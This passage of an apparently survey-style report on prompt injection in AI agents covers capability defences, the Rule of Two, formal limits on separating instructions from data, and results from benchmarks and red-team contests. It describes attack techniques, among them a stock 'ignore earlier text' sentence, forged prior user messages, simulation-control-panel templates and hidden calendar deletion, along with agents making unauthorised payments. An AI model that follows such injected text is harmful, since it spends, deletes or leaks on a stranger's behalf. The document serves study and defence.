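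Hardy's remedy was a system of capabilities, in which a program refers to a file by a token that also carries permission to use it. The user would have had to hand over a token for the debugging file, and had none for the billing file. This works because the compiler can keep the user's tokens apart from its own. A language model receives Maria's request and the stranger's in one sequence and may mix them up. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record reports that the traditional fixes don't apply to such models, which is true of the model itself, but software around it can still limit the permissions that go with a task. If Maria's request gave the assistant permission to pay only the electricity company, the stranger could not get paid just by confusing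 the model.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. An agent is vulnerable if it can read private data, takes in text that an attacker may have written, and has some means of sending information out. Willison advises users never to combine all three. He notes that vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the channel through which data could leave, which doesn't help people who combine tools themselves.

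Meta adapted the idea for developers in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. "Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance.

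Maria's assistant fails both tests. It can read her mailbox, anyone can email it, and it can send messages. If the operator removes the tool for sending messages, and the payment form has no free-text field that could carry data, the assistant passes Willison's test and the stranger can't get the bank statements. But the stranger can still get the money, because the assistant can still make payments and the trifecta only covers stolen data. The assistant still fails Meta's rule, because the payment tool alone counts as [C]. Meta's rule is the better test for any agent that can spend, delete or publish.

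Meta describes three fixes for an email assistant. A [BC] assistant would read only mail from trusted senders. It would miss a bill from a new supplier, and it would still read a hostile message from Tom's account if someone had broken into it. An [AC] assistant would have no access to Maria's mailbox or bank account, so it couldn't do the errand. An [AB] assistant would write only to trusted recipients, or ask Maria to approve the draft, and the same limit could apply to payments. This fix suits Maria best because she already deals with both Tom and the electricity company.

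An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The order matters because hostile text may already be in the context when the agent reaches private data.

According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels any two of the three properties "Safe". That is too strong. If an assistant handles untrusted text and has access to private data, injected text could still make it misreport a bill, and the user might then approve the wrong payment. Meta's own text is more careful, and lists misinformation in answers and users who blindly confirm warnings among the problems its rule doesn't solve.

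### The objection that useful agents break the rules

Many jobs people want agents to do require all three properties. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta restricts. He gives customer records, invoices and source code as examples of private data, and customers' emails and suppliers' documents as examples of untrusted input, so an ordinary office job involves both. Meta concedes that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive. Products have been moving toward more autonomy. Willison notes in his 2026 posts on the trifecta that Anthropic made auto mode, in which its coding agent Claude Code asks for approval less often, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

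One reply is that Meta's rule allows all three properties as long as someone supervises. The National Cyber Security Centre is blunter, saying that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

These replies work well for Maria, who can confirm one unusual payment a week. They work less well for a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour, because a person who has to approve every step will soon stop reading. For that kind of agent, the case for autonomy depends on how reliably models and their safeguards resist injection. Meta's rule applies only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, so it could permit that autonomy later. But the objection shows only that the rules are burdensome, since an owner's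 need for all three properties doesn't make the agent any safer.

### How two surveys divide the surface

Surveys of agent security classify the same attacks differently. Chu uses seven layers: foundation (the trained model), cognitive (planning and reasoning), memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, ecosystem (the packages and servers an agent depends on) and governance. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) uses four: perception, brain, action and interaction.

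| Attack | Changes θ, or yields a copy or substitute? | Chu | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | No | Foundation | Perception |
| Indirect prompt injection | No | Tool execution | Perception |
| Poisoned memory or retrieval documents | No | Memory | Brain and interaction |
| Hostile messages between agents | No | Coordination | Interaction |
| Backdoor in the weights | Yes | Foundation, cognitive or ecosystem | Brain |
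| Model extraction | Yes | Foundation | No entry |

Neither scheme has a layer that matches interaction-level attacks as the θ rule defines them. Chu's scheme has no interaction layer, and its foundation layer groups jailbreaks, which only change what the model reads, with backdoors and model extraction. Hossain and colleagues include an interaction layer, but it covers an agent's dealings with other agents, its environment and its memory stores, which leaves out most prompt injection and all jailbreaking. Their layers also overlap, since a hostile web page can count as indirect injection under perception or as webpage poisoning under interaction.

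The surveys' choice of layers affects which research they find neglected. Hossain and colleagues find that only 4 of the 85 papers they reviewed deal with the action layer, against 56 for perception, and they warn that researchers are neglecting the riskiest part of the agent. In Chu's count, tool execution is the second most studied of the seven layers, with 27 of 144 assignments. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how they classify attacks. If a hostile email leads an agent to make a payment, Chu assigns the attack to tool execution, while Hossain and colleagues assign it to perception.

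Chu also argues that a defence examining only one layer can't detect an attack whose hostile content stays in another. This follows almost directly from Chu's assumption that the layers don't overlap. In practice, hostile text moves between them, as in the refund example, where it passed from a document into memory and then into a tool call.

Truong-Le and colleagues record an attack's entry point, trigger and mechanism separately. This avoids some of these problems because a single layer no longer has to represent the attack's whole path. However, two coders who independently classified 159 attacks by mechanism agreed on only 79% of them.

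## Can a model separate instructions from data? The formal arguments

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries reliably prevent. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. The program first sends the database the command with a blank for the name, and the database treats the visitor's text only as something to fill the blank. If a visitor types a command, the database just searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

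The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the text so far, with no separate ways of handling instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, or can mark outside text as data, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. The NCSC therefore thinks developers may never stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. An application can keep a stranger's email in a separate field only until Γ, the step that joins the parts of the context into one sequence.

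The database can also look up a name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret an email's sentences, including any requests, to summarise it. The model does this with the same weights it uses to interpret Maria's request.

### How the origin of a word gets lost

A model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a token gets the same embedding whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. The model can infer the origin from a token's position and from separators, but an attacker can imitate separators. If it has to guess from the numbers alone, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its smallest possible error rate is

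½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical numbers and 1 if their numbers never overlap. For single tokens, some overlap is certain because both kinds of text use words like "the" and "send". In later layers, the numbers also reflect the surrounding text, which can reveal a lot about where the text came from. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that some overlap remains in those layers.

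The last step of their argument is that developers can train a model on only finitely many versions of a request, while anyone can reword or encode it in endless ways, so good behaviour on the trained versions doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. Their proof supports a weaker claim, that training examples alone can't show that a model is safe. The model might still behave correctly on the versions nobody tried. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small open models, both models refused every time.

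The argument doesn't cover systems that carry a tamper-proof label of origin through every layer, or systems in which software outside the model controls which tool calls are allowed.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, made separation measurable. They treat a model as a function g with one input for instructions and another for data. Take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short unrelated request. The separation score is

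sep(g) = E[Δ(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

Δ measures how much the model's answers differ between the two placements of the probe, and E averages over many examples. A model that simply joins its two inputs answers the same way in both cases and scores 0.

Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues instead gave each probe a "witness", a word that is likely to appear only if the model carries out the probe. In one example, the model must judge whether a paragraph is positive or negative, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has followed the probe. Among the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions, the practical score is the share where it doesn't appear when the probe is in the data.

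They tested nine models on 9,160 examples. The table gives the separation scores of four of them as percentages. The percentage in brackets is how often the model carried out the probe when it was a proper instruction, which is a rough measure of usefulness.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt found | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 (83.3) | 95.3 (96.6) | Not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 (36.7) | 92.4 (15.3) | 95.0 (30.1) |
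| Llama-2 7B | 44.3 (83.3) | 62.6 (59.7) | 93.3 (16.5) |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 (84.8) | 30.8 (86.2) | 97.0 (69.2) |

Further training produced high separation but lowered average usefulness across the seven trained models from 67.8% to 50.0%. A better prompt alone improved GPT-4 on both measures, though GPT-4 had also helped generate the test data, which may have given it an advantage. Even with that prompt, it followed hundreds of probes that it should have ignored.

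The low scores with plain prompts are partly due to the test's design. The models had no separate slot for data, so Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that matching words can also overcount how often models follow probes, because a model may quote a probe without following it.

A later paper, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so that the model receives each token's role along with the token. Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions of the same models, with little loss of usefulness. Attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method needs software that identifies in advance which text is data.

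Training can also do more than the 2024 results suggested. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports models that followed 11.8–13.9% of the probes in data, about a fivefold improvement, while still giving real answers more than 94% of the time. On *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests models with conflicting instructions from different levels, GPT 5.4 averaged 98.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93.1.

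A separation score does not directly measure how often attacks succeed. The probes are harmless, and a model that answers a question about crows in its data might well refuse an instruction there to forward bank statements.

### When the agent has to take directions from what it reads

The definition by Zverev and colleagues assumes that someone has already sorted the input into instructions and data, but the input to many agent tasks isn't sorted this way.

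Suppose a payment server stops responding, and an engineer asks an agent to follow the team's runbook, a document of standard procedures. The agent receives the runbook as a tool result. Its steps are to check the disk, then delete old log files if the disk is more than 90% full or restart the server if it isn't. The engineer never mentioned log files or restarts, so the agent can do the job only by taking instructions from the document.

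*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reproduces a standard defensive prompt that forbids the agent from following "any instructions embedded within tool outputs". An agent that obeyed this rule would read the runbook and do nothing. A narrower rule, to follow the runbook and ignore everything else, would let the agent get the server running again. But if an attacker edited the runbook to add a step that uploads the server's configuration to an outside address for "diagnostics", the agent would follow that step too. The added step has the same form as the genuine ones and is in the document the engineer named.

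The runbook job is a context-dependent task, like Maria's electricity bill. *ARGUS* (2026) defines a context-aware injection as text that an attacker writes for one such task and puts in the item the agent is supposed to consult. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, from five kinds of context-dependent task. None of the eight defences they tested on it combined strong, explainable security with high usefulness and low delay.

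Monitor designers have had to write exceptions for such tasks. The rules in *AgentWatcher* (2026) exempt instructions that the agent needs for its task and content from a source the user names. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, the monitor should not count instructions in that email as injection. This lets ordinary work continue, but it also exempts anything an intruder sends from Alice's account.

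Other monitors estimate how strongly outside text influenced an action. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested one such score on 24 matched cases. In their example, a user asks for a transfer to Alice, and Alice's account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. The payment is the same either way, but in all 24 cases the action looked more like an attack when the tool supplied the value. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an action the user had not authorised. The agent has to rely on the banking tool for the account number, even though the tool has no authority to decide who gets paid.

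### Contextual integrity and faked context

If the form of a sentence can't settle whether an agent should act on it, another test is needed. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) base theirs on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is proper. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The norms refer to five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it.

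Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from sharing information to taking any action. In their account, an injection works by giving the agent a false value for one of the five. For example, a forged system message misstates the sender, and a made-up approval misstates the terms. An email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it may contain no command to the agent. The agent should act only if the approval is real, so a defence that ignores the claim will also block genuine refunds.

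To test this, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising because the emails alone don't show what the user has authorised.

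They then told an assistant only to summarise the emails. Llama 3.3 70B sent an unrequested reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection, did so for 88.2% and 85.1%. The small gap within each pair suggests that the false claims of permission made little difference. The models mostly failed to respect the limits of the user's request.

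Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better at first, replying to 0.67% of such emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the same model rewrite the emails after each failure, in three runs of up to 15 rounds, and this succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. However, these results come from an assistant that had no way to check a claim, because its only tool sent email. Its system prompt also told it to send email without asking the user whenever it judged that appropriate.

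Their formal argument concerns this situation. Suppose Maria's assistant receives an email that quotes a reply from her, approving a new payee account. She may have written the reply, or a stranger may have forged it. If the assistant sees the same thing in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. The forger succeeds with probability *p*, and the assistant wrongly blocks the genuine payment with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An assistant that pays 10% of the time blocks 90% of forged payments, but also 90% of genuine ones.

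The proof doesn't depend on how language models work, so it also holds for a human clerk or for a model that separates instructions from data perfectly. It stops applying once the assistant can tell the two worlds apart, for instance by searching Maria's sent mail or asking her. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such indistinguishable pairs of worlds may not exist in every deployment. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

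Stating permissions more clearly can also help. In another of their tests, a colleague's email asked for an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

### The Defense Trilemma

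Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on wrappers, which are defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) score how unsafe the model's behaviour is on prompt x, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A wrapper W turns each prompt x into W(x). A designer might want it to be:

- continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites
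- utility-preserving, so that W(x) = x for every safe prompt
- complete, so that f(W(x)) < τ for every prompt

No wrapper can have all three properties if f is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. (The proof also needs a technical condition that keeps distinct prompts apart.)

To see why, suppose the prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof works the same way, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

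Giving up any one of the properties removes the problem. A wrapper that doesn't have to be continuous can map every value of 0.5 or above to 0, and one that doesn't have to preserve usefulness can replace every prompt with the same harmless one.

The basic theorem shows only that some prompt scores exactly τ, which is harmless if the model politely refuses at that score. A stronger version shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the score rises too steeply at the edge of the safe region for the wrapper to offset. Bhatt and colleagues tested this version on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 82 prompts arranged on a grid. With a smooth wrapper, all three prompts that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did so, but the researchers had designed that wrapper to move prompts mostly in directions that hardly change the score. A wrapper that could jump up to eight grid steps left no prompts unsafe.

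Real prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so continuity is a strange thing to require of a wrapper. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete and utility-preserving wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. But a filter that replaces every hostile prompt with a harmless one does this by design, so the finite version rules out very little that a defender would want. Bhatt and colleagues say their results leave room for safety training, architectural changes, hard blocklists, output checks and human review.

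*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) derives a limit on output checks from the theory of computation. Some policies, such as a ban on writing programs that never finish, are undecidable, which means no program can tell in every case whether an output complies. If a model can produce any output, a guard that blocks every violation of such a policy must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. But an exact guard exists for any decidable policy, such as the easily checked rule that Maria's assistant may pay only the accounts on a list.

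### Why the theorems give no attack rate

These theorems show that some failure exists, or that no guarantee of a certain kind is possible. None of them sets a lower bound on how often attacks succeed against a real system, because that depends on how often attackers find a failure within the attempts they have. Similarly, every password-protected account has an input that opens it, but we can't infer from this how often thieves get in. The theorems are therefore compatible with the falling attack success rates that developers report for newer models.

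The 50% in the trade-off proved by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian applies only to requests that the agent can't tell apart from genuine ones. If Maria's assistant received one such request a year, it could handle every other email correctly and the theorem would still hold.

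## Controlled attacks: fixed test suites, competitions and automated attackers

No theorem predicts how often attacks succeed, so researchers have to measure it by attacking agents under controlled conditions. In the earliest studies, they ran the same attack texts against every model. Later, researchers offered prizes to people who could write new attacks and revise them after each failure, and in 2026 OpenAI described a model it had trained to do the same. The measured success rates depend heavily on which kind of attacker the researchers used.

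### The first fixed suites

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 planted instructions to make 1,054 tests of indirect injection. Each request leads the agent to read something an outsider can edit, such as a product review or a shared note. In one test, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the planted instructions direct the agent to do immediate harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door. The other 32 direct it to steal data by fetching it and then emailing it to the attacker.

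Zhan and colleagues tested only part of the agent loop. They assumed that the agent had already called the right tool, gave it a prepared result containing the planted instruction, and recorded what it did next. GPT-4, prompted to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, carried out 24% of the attacks. The rate rose to 47% when a stock sentence before each instruction told the model to ignore everything it had read earlier. A version of GPT-4 trained to call tools carried out far fewer, 6.6% without the sentence and 7.1% with it. With Claude 2, adding the sentence lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because the phrase is so overused that it makes an attack easier to recognize.

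*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on complete tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agents chose their own tools, and some tasks took as many as 18 calls. The test suite has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which are paired within each setting to make 629 security tests. One banking task resembles Maria's errand. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker tries to take as much money as possible from the account.

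Program code scores each run by checking the state of the simulated world afterwards, for example whether the money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They reported three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects.
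- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security tests in which the attacker reaches the goal.

An agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of zero but also a benign utility of zero, so readers need to consider the two figures together.

Success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned, to zero for a goal that required two unrelated harmful actions. An attack that addressed the model and the user by their correct names succeeded 47.7% of the time, but getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

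*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests jailbreaks with 110 openly malicious requests in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Variants that leave out details or name the first tool to call bring the total to 440. Each request takes several tool calls, and the tools are harmless imitations. The harm score gives partial credit for each part of the task the agent gets right, so a jailbreak scores poorly if it overcomes the refusal but leaves the agent unable to finish. The test suite also includes harmless counterparts of the requests, which measure how well each agent works when it has no reason to refuse.

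| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals | Harm score, with jailbreak | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

The jailbreak was a single template from earlier work on chatbots, slightly adapted for tool calls and tuned mainly on one example. Attackers didn't need it for Mistral Large 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful requests it no longer refused, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless counterparts, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. In a test with more random variation between answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average harm score was 65.1%, but the best of five attempts averaged 79.7%.

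### Why fixed suites go stale

A test suite is saturated when the best models score so well that their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes the company's automated attacker, says OpenAI's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness evaluations, but doesn't name the evaluations.

Injection suites are especially prone to saturation because their attack texts become public, and developers can train models on those texts or similar ones. A model may then score almost perfectly because it has learned what the published attacks look like. Claude 2's response to the stock sentence may have been an early example. The tasks in a suite, such as paying a bill from a file, can stay realistic for years even after its attack texts are outdated.

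Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack, and designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks and defences. A study that runs only the original attacks still has the same problem as any fixed suite. Andriushchenko and colleagues withheld 30% of their tasks from publication, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the test but doesn't help if developers have trained the model to resist the jailbreak template itself.

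Saturation also depends on the models under test. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) is a new fixed suite about running computer networks, with attacks hidden in support tickets, logs and runbooks. Three small open models, with no added defence, chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. A business that runs a small model on its own machines can't assume that the model resists attacks as well as the newest commercial ones do.

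### LivePI: attacking a real installation

Zhao and colleagues addressed a different weakness of the early suites, which was that their tools were simulated. For LivePI, they rented a server and installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. They gave the agent working test accounts for email and three chat services, a web browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker had five possible goals, including transferring cryptocurrency, turning off the firewall and forwarding a summary of the inbox.

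The researchers ran 169 attacks on each of five models. They used a language model to judge the results and, for attack goals with a concrete effect, also checked evidence such as sent mail and transaction records.

| Where the attack text was | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% (all five models) | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
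| Local files | 50 | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (the other four) |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% (four models) | 20% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| All | 169 | 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In the group chat test, all five models treated a stranger's request as their owner's, because group messages reach the model in the slot meant for the user's own messages. The attacks worked even from an account that OpenClaw didn't allow to message it privately. Testing a live installation exposed this flaw, which lies at least partly in the software around the model. A simulation that presented chat messages as tool results would have missed it.

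The overall failure rates depend on how many attacks the researchers wrote for each channel. Fifteen of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures were in group chats. It failed in only 3 of the 154 attacks in other channels, or about 2%. Its overall failure rate was 10.7%, but it would be about 30% if the five channels counted equally. The rates for the channels an agent uses are therefore more useful to its operator than the total, though the repository figures come from only four attacks.

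LivePI is more realistic than its predecessors, but it is still a fixed suite. Most of the attacks come from ten reusable templates, the researchers didn't revise them after failures, and they didn't report repeated runs. Developers can train models to resist these templates too.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

Human attackers can learn from a refusal and try something else. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan AI ran a public competition with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, and that they elicited every target behaviour from every model.

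In each scenario, the agent had a role, a set of tools and some rules, and the contestant had a goal. In one, the agent was a medical clerk and the contestant, playing a patient, had to obtain another patient's records. In another, the agent looked up local events for a user, and the contestant had to write the description of one event so that the agent would delete the user's entire 2025 calendar. Contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking.

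Programs, panels of language models, or both judged most entries, and contestants could appeal, with a human judge as the last resort. A few of the recorded successes are not real violations, because some contestants tricked the judges instead of the agent. For example, one goal was to make an agent write in French against its rules, and a contestant met it by asking for the word "week-end" a hundred times.

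Indirect attacks succeeded in a much larger share of sessions than direct ones. The table breaks the rates down by type of violation.

| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |
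| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

It's tempting to conclude that indirect attacks are easier, and the gap does appear in all three categories that have both figures. But the direct and indirect attacks took place in different scenarios. The medical clerk's instructions explicitly forbade it to look up other patients, while the calendar assistant had no rule against deleting events, which was part of its normal job. The contestant attacking the clerk had to overcome a written prohibition. The one attacking the calendar assistant only had to make a permitted action seem wanted. (Not every indirect scenario was so lenient. A hiring assistant had orders to give the lowest score to any CV that contained instructions to score it highly.)

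A fair comparison would test the same agent on the same forbidden goal through each channel and give both sets of attackers equal time. The competition also let indirect attackers see the conversation and the agent's response, an advantage they would rarely have elsewhere. Someone who leaves a hostile event listing on a real website may never find out who read it, whereas a jailbreaker always sees the reply. Still, in these scenarios, the models of early 2025 often followed instructions planted in tool results.

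Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks for its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per target behaviour, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the share came close to 100% for most models. These figures are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. An attacker starting from nothing would do worse, but one who collects other people's successful attacks has much the same advantage.

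Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on many others, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably safer. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The published success rates leave out four scenarios from a pilot round.

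Each contestant controlled one passage in one outside source, such as an email or a comment in a file. The earlier part of the conversation was already written, and contestants could read all of it before writing the attack. They also knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. The agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls. Contestants couldn't follow up within that turn, but they could start again with a revised text as often as they liked.

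In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues included this condition because users tend to look only at the final answer, even when they could inspect the log of tool calls. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then see a summary that looks normal and miss the deadline. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer revealed the attack.

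The conditions on the final answer lower the measured rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the conditions in only about half of those cases, so its published rate is 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and its final answer met the conditions in about a quarter of the cases in which it took the action. The published rates understate the danger of irreversible actions, because a user whose agent transfers money has lost it even if the agent then mentions the transfer.

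| Type of agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Calls tools | 4.82% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 3.13% |
| Writes code | 2.51% |

The order in this table doesn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on computer use (1.1%) than on tool calling (0.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts on computer use. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, while some of the tool scenarios used a language model to simulate the tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real transcripts looked more like safety training data. If so, the low coding rate may partly reflect how the researchers built the test.

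Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the contest, in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though its attack success rate was only 0.5%. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, since real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the tools. That is reasonable for attackers as skilled as the contestants, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often. The competition also ran without any filters that vendors normally use, and with extended reasoning switched off in most of the models that have it. Both choices could have made the tested models more vulnerable than real products.

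### Attacks travel better from strong models to weak ones

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues ran each of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. They could then compare the model each attack first worked on with the other models it worked on.

Only 44 attacks in the set came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, but they worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These attacks succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

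Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to beat a robust model exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain much of the pattern, because a text that gets past the hardest defence has passed a stricter test than one that beat an easy target, and so will probably work on other models too. Either way, an attacker gains more from practising on a strong model than on a weak one. An attacker with only a weaker open model to practise on will develop many attacks that fail on the real target, which is one reason stolen weights of a leading model would be so useful for preparing injections.

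Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In these texts, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and that the attacker's text was the control panel. A defender can train a model to reject this template, but its success on so many models suggests that developers share the underlying problem.

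The replayed attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, but these overall rates need more careful interpretation because the set contains far more attacks that originally beat weak models than strong ones. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally beaten. Developers have since used the Arena's attacks to test newer models, and those scores also measure resistance to old attacks that weren't written with the newer models in mind.

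### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

People are slow and expensive, and they can't write enough attacks to train a model on. OpenAI therefore trained a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. The company described it in July 2026 and keeps it for internal use.

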